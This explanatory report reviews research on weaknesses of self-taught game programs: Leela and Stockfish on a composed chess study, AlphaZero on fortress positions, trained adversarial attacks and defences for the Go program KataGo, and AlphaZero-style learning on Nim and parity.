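Gijs van Breukelen, a Dutch composer of chess problems, created a much deeper test in 1970. The English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. The original has a small flaw, but in a corrected version White forces checkmate in 15 moves. White is behind in material, gives up a knight on the third move, and has to promote a pawn to a piece weaker than a queen.

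In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the corrected puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela. Stockfish found the mate after searching about 1.9 billion positions, which took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela had not found it after 60 million positions. It ranked the winning first move, a knight check, fourth and gave White less than a 5% chance of winning with it. Leela's policy had given the check a prior probability of 7.4% and another knight move 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the latter.

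The two engines run on different hardware, so comparing them on equal numbers of positions would not be fair. Maharaj and colleagues based their comparison on the programs' speeds in a major computer tournament, where Stockfish examined about 1,100 positions for every one Leela examined. By that standard, they had given Leela 34 times as much computing as Stockfish.

When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million positions. In the failed attempt, it had spent about 4.4 million of its 60 million positions (7.4%) on that move. If that share had stayed constant, about 75 million positions in total might have been enough, so Leela may have been fairly close to the solution, though still very slow. Stockfish needed about 500 million positions from the same point, which by the tournament standard is about a twelfth of the computing Leela used.

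Maharaj and colleagues conclude that a broad, efficient search may still be the most robust way to build an engine. One puzzle can't establish that, and they call for a larger set of chess studies to test it. The result is also weak evidence about hand-coded judgment, because Stockfish 14 used a neural network trained partly on Leela's evaluations. The engines therefore differed mainly in how they searched.

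### Practice on hard positions, and teams of players

Self-taught players may fail on such positions because they are unable to learn them or because they have never encountered them. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested this with AlphaZero on two sets of positions collected to trick engines. The Challenge set contains puzzles with several moves to find. The Penrose set contains 53 fortresses and similar positions. In one, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, White is far behind in material but can draw by moving its king only to white squares. AlphaZero's value network rated that position as a win for White, and its search changed that rating to a loss.

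The team then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions:

| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Self-play that also starts from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| The same, with more exploration | 94.11% | 100% |

AlphaZero's network can therefore learn to handle these positions, but ordinary self-play had not taught it to. AlphaZero solved 88.24% when the team trained it on a random part of the Penrose set and tested it on the rest, but only 11.76% when they trained it on one of the two Penrose positions and tested it on the other. Training helped with similar positions but much less with dissimilar ones. A person who understands why one fortress holds can often recognise a different one, but AlphaZero showed little sign of having learned that general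 idea.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to see whether their blind spots would differ. All ten shared one network, with an extra input that identified the player. The main player was trained only to win, while the other nine were also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. On a new position, every player searched for a move, and a rule based on the search results picked one of those moves.

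The team solved more puzzles than the main player, but the gains were modest. With the longest training and 100 million simulations per position, the team solved 9.16% more of 200 hard positions from computer-chess enthusiasts when a rule picked which player to use. On four other sets, including Challenge and Penrose, the gain was less than 2% or nothing. The rule often picked the wrong player when another had the solution. If a puzzle counts as solved when any player solves it, the gains ranged from about 2.5% to 16%. In matches against an ordinary AlphaZero, the team was about 50 Elo stronger, because different players did best in different openings.

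Practice on the right positions helped far more than diversity did, but someone has to know in advance which positions those are. A diverse team can sometimes solve a position that nobody anticipated.

### Do such positions occur in real games?

Composed puzzles rarely resemble positions from real games, so a program that fails them may still be completely reliable in practice. A similar objection applies to the tablebase counts, which give every legal position equal weight, however unlikely it is to occur. In competition, Leela can also look up endgame results in tablebases instead of relying on its network.

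The objection doesn't cover all the errors. The missed mate in five comes from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12, and one of the failures Fluri and colleagues found comes from a master-level game. Leela recommended a rook move for Black there and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but after the move was played, the estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate.

With 400 visits, Leela's score changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 0.03% of middlegame positions. At that rate, if a game contained 30 middlegame decisions, roughly one game in a hundred would include a change that large. Not all of these changes would mean a blunder, since the first score may have been the wrong one. Tournament games also allow far more search than 400 visits. The estimate assumes that Leela's games resemble those of human masters.

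An opponent can steer a game into positions that would otherwise be rare. Zahavy and colleagues recall that in 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the program overreached. They add that such successes have become rarer as engines have improved.

Leela has improved too, so the tablebase counts from 2021 may not match its error rates today. The newer transformer network that Sandmann and colleagues studied reached ratings between about 2,100 and 2,300 on the website Lichess without any search, well above most human players. Yet among the puzzles that an inner layer solved and the full network got wrong, 45.6% ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. Leela's policy network still misses some very short wins, and Leela depends on search to find them.

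## KataGo and the attack on circular groups

Most of the Leela errors described in this report come from positions that researchers composed, sampled or looked up. KataGo, an open-source Go program, made errors that lost it whole games played from an empty board. David Wu released KataGo in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals practise against it or use it to analyse their games. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, but Wu also gave its network some hand-coded information about each position.

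### Capture and liberties

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When a player fills the last liberty of an opponent's group, that player removes the whole group from the board.

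A circular group forms a closed loop around some enemy stones. If other enemy stones surround the loop from outside, the two sides race to capture each other's stones. Suppose a black loop has five liberties, the white stones inside it have three, and the groups neither share nor gain liberties. White needs five moves to capture the loop. Black can save it by capturing the stones inside, which takes three moves. If White moves first, Black can ignore the first move but has to answer the second. If Black ignores that one too, White's third move leaves the loop with two liberties, and White fills both before Black can make a third move.

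### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with a variation on AlphaZero's method that they call victim-play. The attacker starts with random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, which learns nothing from the games. Training uses only the positions where it is the attacker's turn, so the attacker doesn't learn to imitate KataGo. Its network is small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels in KataGo's. (A channel is a grid of activations with one number for each point on the board.)

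The attacker's search also differs from AlphaZero's in how it predicts the opponent's replies. AlphaZero uses its own network, because its opponent in self-play is a copy of itself, whereas the attacker uses KataGo's policy network. The researchers had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights. To save computation, the attacker usually predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo were playing without search, even when KataGo was searching thousands of positions per move.

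A player with random weights would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and learn very little. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network of mid-2022, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The attacker trained on about a million games, compared with about 57 million for KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to about 10%.

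### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these experiments, almost every stone left on the board counts instead, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

The first attacker took advantage of this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. A human would have considered those stones dead. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won, and the attacker passed too. The attacker scored its corner, while its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring most of its own territory. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. After its last move, on average, KataGo predicted a win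 by 135 points but lost by 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that people don't normally decide games this way, and that KataGo would win under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, most often this one, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo end games as humans do. Passing was therefore a mistake under those rules, but it is weak evidence that KataGo misjudges which stones are dead.

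The attack needed little skill. An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. A little search prevented the mistake behind these losses, and the attacker could no longer beat the 2022 network once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

With one hand-coded rule added, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the attacker. The rule lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves outside territory that the opponent can never take. But this created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass. The rule forbids passing there, and another attacker learned to win by setting up such standoffs. Anyone who knows Go can see from the rule why this happens, but Wang and colleagues report that they discovered the weakness only when an attacker used it.

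### The circular attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. This attacker plays poorly from the start, and KataGo soon has a large lead. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a loop of stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the attacker surrounds the loop. KataGo could save the loop with simple moves but plays elsewhere. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the loop.

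The attack worked at every level of search the researchers tried:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, a move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

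More search does help KataGo. An expert on the team identified KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games against an earlier, weaker attacker. KataGo had missed that chance in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight. However, the attacker adapts to deeper search. In 25 games that it won against KataGo at a low level of search, it captured the loop an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five decisive positions that the team tested from games it had lost with a million visits.

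The attack is a strategy that people can learn, not just a fixed sequence of moves. The team's expert studied the attacker's games and then used its method without a computer's help:

1. Place a small group and let the program surround it with a loop.
2. Surround the loop, while securing enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.
3. Make the capture certain before the program reacts.

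The expert won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo player on an online Go server. The expert also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several strong Go programs the same way. The trained attacker won far less often against programs it had not practised against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Even so, the best human players almost never beat either program by ordinary means.

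### Strong players can lose to weak ones

The attacker is a beginner by human standards. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays normally. Circular results like these are called non-transitive.

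Elo ratings cannot describe such results, because they place all players on a single scale. A 97.3% win rate would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that even with 512 visits, KataGo is more than 600 points above the best human. The attacker would therefore be at least 1,200 points above the best human, yet it loses to beginners. KataGo's rating reliably predicts its results against ordinary opponents, but not against one trained specifically to beat it.

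Non-transitivity also shows that this was an attack rather than better play. Anyone with enough computing power could in principle beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program, without revealing any particular flaw. But a player who beats KataGo and loses to novices must be exploiting a specific weakness.

The attack on KataGo is a clear exception to a pattern that Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2020. They argued that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve, so cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors should be common among beginners and rare among superhuman programs.

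As the attacker got better at beating later versions of KataGo, it won less often against a very early, weaker one. The team's expert suspected from the games that the early version didn't understand the trap either. It made many defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A stronger player that doesn't see the danger has more reason to skip such moves.

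At 4,096 visits, the attack beats KataGo in 97.3% of games, so KataGo's exploitability, as defined earlier, is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 out of a possible 1. At 10 million visits, the attack wins 72%, which gives a lower bound of 0.44. For the AlphaZero agent that Timbers and colleagues exploited, the lower bound was 0.30 at 800 visits. Better attacks on AlphaZero may exist, so these bounds don't show that KataGo is less robust.

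That AlphaZero agent's strength is also unclear, because nobody had tested it against people and it is not public. Wang and colleagues compared it with three players of known strength, and their estimates ranged from about the level of the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. Their attack on KataGo is therefore stronger evidence that a clearly superhuman player can have a serious weakness.

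### Earlier failures and KataGo's hand-made inputs

Wu had already dealt with several known weaknesses of self-taught Go programs by giving KataGo human knowledge. Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with Wu, describe the main ones:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | What KataGo does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders | Programs misjudge whether a long chase will succeed, even with thousands of visits | A hand-coded routine solves ladders and gives the network the result |
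| Liberty counts | Programs overlook that someone can capture a large, oddly shaped group on the next move | A routine counts liberties and gives the network the result |
| Complicated openings | Some openings need unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage | Wu added a large collection of variations to the training |
| Mirror Go | The opponent copies every move on the opposite side of the board | No special measure, since a good move usually breaks the symmetry |

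KataGo thus did not learn purely from scratch, and a lack of human knowledge does not fully explain why the circular attack works. Wu's additions worked where he knew the problem and could write down a solution, but they did not cover circular groups, which are very rare in normal games.

The liberty counts describe only the current position, but the safety of a circular group depends on how many moves each side will need in the capturing race. The network still has to compute that, or the search has to find it.

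Another failure occurs in a hand-built position with several separate black groups and two empty points between each pair of neighbours. Black can win by joining all the groups and then capturing a large white group. Black can do this by following a simple rule. If White plays in one of the gaps, Black fills the other point in that gap, and otherwise Black joins any two groups that are still separate. But when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because Black has to follow the rule for many moves without a mistake. The losses are evidence that KataGo is not an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense, but they don't count against its being a champion, because it would never have to reach this position in a real game.

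### What happens inside the network

According to Wu, the network misjudges circular groups because it counts the same liberties repeatedly. Information moves through the network from each point to its neighbours, so a running count of liberties could pass from stone to stone along a group. The count would stop at the end of a straight line, but in a loop it would return to the start and continue if nothing marked the starting point. A loop with four liberties would seem to have eight after two circuits and twelve after three, and the network would rate it as very safe.

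This fits the attack, in which KataGo predicts with confidence that nearly dead groups will survive. However, nobody in these studies has found such a count in the network. Wang and colleagues examined its activations using pairs of nearly identical positions, with the loop closed in one and broken in the other. In one pair, taken from a real game, the only difference was the colour of a single stone. This difference changed the score by at most one point and affected neither the best next moves nor the safety of any group, but KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

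The activations were similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with a later one that had trained on circular groups. They did not stand out in a control pair where the loop was already broken and the change did not affect it.

Tseng and colleagues write that today's best Go programs fail to represent circular shapes. The layer 26 results suggest something slightly different: part of the network responds to whether a loop is closed, but the network then evaluates the group's safety incorrectly. Unlike Jenner and colleagues in their work on Leela, the team did not alter the channels directly, so it is not known whether these channels cause the error or only reflect one made earlier. Differences between the original and retrained networks were already growing around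 layer 21.

### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions with circular groups. He chose the positions by hand and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As players found other forms of the attack, he added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

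This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of its 400 games against a network from May 2023 that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. It won 47% of games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 with 100,000 visits. It still captured circular groups, but along the side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the undefended network of 2022 fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that the two networks had somewhat different weaknesses.

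Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on networks with more of this training. They also found an attack that doesn't involve circular groups, and named it the gift attack. It relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo plays an unnecessary stone, which lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but superko forbids this, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits.

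KataGo's network has a hand-coded input that marks moves forbidden by superko, the rule against repeating a board position. That input probably didn't help against the gift attack because the ban takes effect only after KataGo has given away stones and the attacker has captured them. Giving them away would gain KataGo nothing even without superko, so the rule can't fully explain the mistake. More search made the attack much less effective.

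In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a new circular attack to KataGo's training. Another circular attacker, which used longer and larger loops, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues reasoned that a program might become robust if it faced one new attack after another. They trained the 2022 KataGo network over nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the updated defender.

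Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had practised against, provided it used some search, and it could usually beat the earlier attackers too. But the attackers kept finding new circular groups that differed in size, position on the board and the arrangement of stones inside the loop. The defender had to learn these variations largely one by one, although a person finds them about equally easy to defend against.

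The last attacker beat the last defender in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. In a stricter test, a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won only 4% when the defender searched more deeply, at 4,096 visits.

The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender. The attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

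These are some of the main results, including those for a third defence, a transformer network:

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original circular attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted circular attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
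| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loops | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | New circular attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | Adapted circular attack | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues judge these results by a standard they call human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of a program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill who doesn't know what will happen next. The program is not human-robust if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. None of the defended programs met this standard. An amateur can almost always defeat the circular attacks by capturing the stones inside the loop in time, and the gift attack by not making the gift.

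The defences increased the amount of computing needed for an attack. The original attacker was already winning 94% of games at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 days of computing on one graphics processor. The attacker that won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at the same number of visits needed about 3,700 days.

### Is self-play the cause?

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines a point with its neighbours. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for larger groups. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, in which any point can exchange information with any other in a single layer. It learned only from games against itself. With 32,768 visits per move it played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

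After further training against the transformer, a circular attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. The transformer had much less training than KataGo, though, and a larger or better-trained one might do better.

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. The programs that have it were built by different teams but learn in the same basic way. If both copies in a self-play game misjudge an endangered loop as safe, neither will try to capture it, and the game won't reveal the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that deep learning in general could also be the cause.

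Another experiment complicates the case against self-play. For *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One network was fully convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both on 24 of the games that Wang and colleagues had published. A measure of the attack's likelihood of success was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. The mixed network also recognised ladders more accurately, at 80% compared with 59%.

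The convolutional network had the weakness even though it learned from human games, so self-play can't be the only cause. Circular groups are also rare in human games, and both kinds of training may provide too few examples. But the nine-round defender trained on a great many circular groups and still failed on new variations, so a lack of examples may explain why the weakness arose but not why it was so hard to remove.

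The mixed network's result is encouraging but limited, because Ju and colleagues tested the network on a fixed set of games instead of training a new attacker against it. KataGo's defences also did well against attacks that could not adapt.

### Adding two meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for errors by changing positions instead of playing against the program. They added one or two stones that should make no difference and checked whether the program then chose a bad move. They called a stone meaningless if playing it was worth no more than passing:

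|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η

Here s is the original position, s′ is the position after the extra stone with the same player to move, and η is a small tolerance. V is the chance of winning estimated by an "examiner", a strong Go program using 800 simulations. The examiner could make the same mistake as the program under test, so the researchers also had it consider the best move from the original position.

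The attack succeeded if the program played well in the original position but chose a clearly losing move after the change. With two extra stones, it worked on more than 90% of games when the networks played without search. KataGo with 50 simulations failed in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. In one example, it saved four of its stones when it could have captured a much larger white group. Amateur players checked a sample of the failures and agreed in 90% of cases that the move was obviously worse.

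Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could use this in a game. An attacker who could place stones for KataGo would have easier ways to win. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the extra stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen to waste a move.

These objections matter less when someone uses KataGo to analyse a position, because a student may well enter a game in which both players have made pointless moves. Lan and colleagues showed that KataGo's judgement can depend on irrelevant details. The main reservation is the small amount of search. Most users would let KataGo search far more than 50 positions, and Lan and colleagues found that more simulations generally made the attack harder.

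### Other ways to train

Both groups of researchers suggest methods that might prevent such weaknesses, though neither tested them in Go. One is counterfactual regret minimisation, which has beaten professional poker players. After each decision, the program calculates its regret for every alternative, meaning how much more it would have earned by choosing that one. It adds up the regrets over time and chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

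p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0), summed over all options b

For example, a player picks rock and loses to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player picks paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium.

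The method keeps separate totals for each situation, which is impossible in a game the size of Go. A neural network could estimate the totals, but it might then misjudge unfamiliar positions for the same reasons KataGo's network does. DeepNash uses a related method to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game even larger than Go.

League training keeps a population of players instead of one. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, this way. A related method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly computes an equilibrium mixture of the existing players, trains a new player to beat that mixture, and adds the new player to the population. If the training step is good enough, new players should discover strategies like the circular attack, and later players should learn to resist them.

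The nine-round experiment was a simple version of this idea, and its main obstacle was the computation needed to find attacks. Tseng and colleagues call for methods that use less computation and produce a wider variety of attackers, and they suggest letting the defender keep learning during an attack. All the attackers described here could practise without limit against an opponent that never changed. That is realistic for a program anyone can download, but not for one whose owner monitors and updates it.

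Their tests end with the May 2024 KataGo network, so they don't show how robust the 2025 and 2026 networks are. In the title of his 2023 forum post, Wu claimed only that KataGo "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". To check a newer network, someone would have to train a new attacker against it, because beating the old attackers shows only that it has learned to counter their particular methods.

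### The missing comparison with hand-coded programs

The attacks on KataGo don't show that hand-coded Go programs are more robust, because none of these studies tested an older hand-coded program on circular groups. Wang and colleagues use two older programs, GnuGo and Pachi, only to estimate how strong the exploited AlphaZero agent was.

A hand-coded program would probably not count the liberties of a loop twice. The usual routine for counting them marks each point it has visited, so it stops when it gets back to the start. But an exact count doesn't determine who will win the race to capture, and KataGo has exact counts too. GnuGo, a hand-coded program, is also far weaker than KataGo, so an attacker trained against GnuGo would probably find many other ways to win.

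A fair test would separate this one weakness from general strength. Researchers could give GnuGo the decisive positions from the published games, in which a single move saves the loop, along with matching positions in which the loop is broken. If GnuGo did equally well on both sets, its handling of these positions would not depend on whether the loop was closed, even if it played the rest of the game badly.

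## Nim, a game with a one-line solution

Nim is a children's game in which players take counters from heaps. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901, a one-line rule that gives the right move in every position. Researchers can therefore check whether a self-taught player has learned the rule or only some of the positions it covers. When KataGo loses a circular group in Go, by contrast, identifying the mistake takes a human expert or a much deeper search.

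### The nim-sum

Two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player chooses one heap and takes any number of counters from it, from one to the whole heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians call Nim an impartial game because both players have the same moves available in any position, unlike in chess, where each side moves only its own pieces.

To find the right move, write the size of each heap in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or an even number of 1s. An odd column gives a 1 and an even column a 0, and together these digits form the nim-sum. For a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, written [1,3,5,7,9], it works out as follows:

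| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. The player to move loses against perfect play if the nim-sum is 0 and can win otherwise. A winning move is any move that makes the nim-sum 0. The only one here is to take the whole heap of nine, which leaves [1,3,5,7], where every binary column has an even number of 1s.

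The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one column. If every column is even, any move makes some column odd. If some columns are odd, the player can pick a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip its digits in all the odd columns. The heap gets smaller, because its highest changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the move is legal, and every column is now even. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so a player who keeps restoring 0 eventually takes the last counter.

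If ⊕ denotes this kind of addition, a hand-coded player needs only one instruction: calculate n, the nim-sum of all the heaps, find a heap h for which h ⊕ n is smaller than h, and reduce it to h ⊕ n. If there is no such heap, the position is lost and the player can make any move. The instruction works for any number of heaps without search, so the player is both a champion and an expert. Anyone can read the instruction and prove that it is correct.

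### A self-taught player on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style player on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board was [1,3,5,7,9], and the larger boards added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. The final version of their study appeared in *Machine Learning* in 2026. The player's network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory. Its input was a row of 1s for counters still present and 0s for counters removed, with a marker between heaps.

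Results got much worse as the board grew. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the rules of Nim, and gives the score of a program that answers "winning" for every position:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Always answering "winning" | Policy network compared with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% | Much better |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% | Better, by a smaller margin |
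| 7 | 645,120 | near 50% | 93.6% | Almost the same |

Most Nim positions are wins for the player to move, so these accuracies are less informative than they look. Zhou and Riis tested the five-heap network on all 3,840 positions, of which only 384 are losses. A program that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time, so an accuracy of 90% is no evidence that the network had learned the nim-sum. On seven heaps, Zhou and Riis compare the result with random guessing, but if their 10,000 test positions were a fair sample, the network did far worse than it would have by always predicting a win.

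The way self-play labels positions may explain this. The eventual winner is to move in about half of the positions in a self-play game, so about half of the labels are "winning". A network that cannot tell the positions apart will learn to predict values near 0, and whether each value falls just above or just below 0 is close to chance. The network's output for the seven-heap opening fits this explanation, because it rated the results of all the moves near 0. Measuring accuracy separately on won and lost positions would show much more clearly what each network had learned.

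The policy results are harder to dismiss, because the right move depends on the exact nim-sum. The players' Elo ratings against their own earlier versions still rose on all three boards, though on seven heaps the rating stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. A player can therefore beat its earlier versions more and more often while its policy remains almost as bad as random.

### One move away from the opening

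On the five-heap opening, the policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. But if the opponent moves first and takes two counters from the heap of seven, leaving [1,3,5,5,9], the same network is badly wrong.

A person who knows the rule can solve this position quickly. The two heaps of five cancel out, which leaves 1, 3 and 9. Since 1 ⊕ 3 = 2, the winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, leaving two. The policy instead gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. That leaves [1,3,5,5,1], and the opponent wins by removing the heap of three, which leaves two matching pairs.

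Search did not correct the mistake. The table gives the share of visits that went to the winning move:

| Simulations | Share for the winning move | Approximate number of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 1 |
| 256 | 0.39% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 9 |

Zhou and Riis blame the policy's overconfidence, but the value network must also have rated the winning move too low. It correctly rated the position after the policy's top move as almost certainly lost, at −0.99, and it also rated the next three moves as bad. If its first evaluation after the winning move had been close to +1, the search would have returned to that move at once.

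The search did better on a six-heap position, [1,3,3,5,4,10]. The matching threes cancel, and 1 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 4 = 0, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of ten. The policy gave its four highest probabilities to losing moves, but with less confidence, the highest being 47.4%. The winning move had 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

The seven-heap opening has three winning moves: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (Zhou and Riis list the first as taking seven from the heap of nine, which loses.) The policy spread its probability almost evenly over all 49 legal moves. After four million simulations, the second and third winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the roughly 2% each would have received if the visits had been divided equally.

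### Parity, and why partial information does not help

The parity of a row of 0s and 1s is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column. The last digit is also the parity of the total number of counters on the board.

Neural networks usually learn by finding partial clues and improving on them. In chess, for example, a network that can only count pieces already predicts the result better than chance. Parity has no partial clues. If each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a network given 19 of 20 digits still can't predict the parity of all 20 better than chance.

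In Nim, too, hiding one heap can remove all information about who is winning. Suppose someone covers the last of the five heaps, which can hold zero to nine counters. The nim-sum of the other four is always between 0 and 7, so exactly one of the ten possible sizes for the hidden heap makes the position lost. If all ten sizes are equally likely, the chance that the position is lost is 10%, whatever the visible heaps are.

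This is strictly true only when the hidden heap can match every possible nim-sum of the others. For example, if the first heap, which has at most one counter, is covered and the visible heaps have a nim-sum of 8, the position must be winning. But it correctly describes how Nim differs from chess, where you usually still have a good idea of who is ahead when a corner of the board is covered.

Self-play makes the problem worse because some of its labels are wrong. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier experiments, where a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network's accuracy on parity to chance, even for rows of moderate length. If the network never does better than chance, it can't guide the search to better moves, so the next set of training games is no better than the last.

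### How well the experiments support the parity explanation

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In one, they replaced the network with a lookup table and left the rest of the training the same. Parity isn't an obstacle for a table, because it learns a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table's policy was about 80% accurate, roughly double the network's accuracy.

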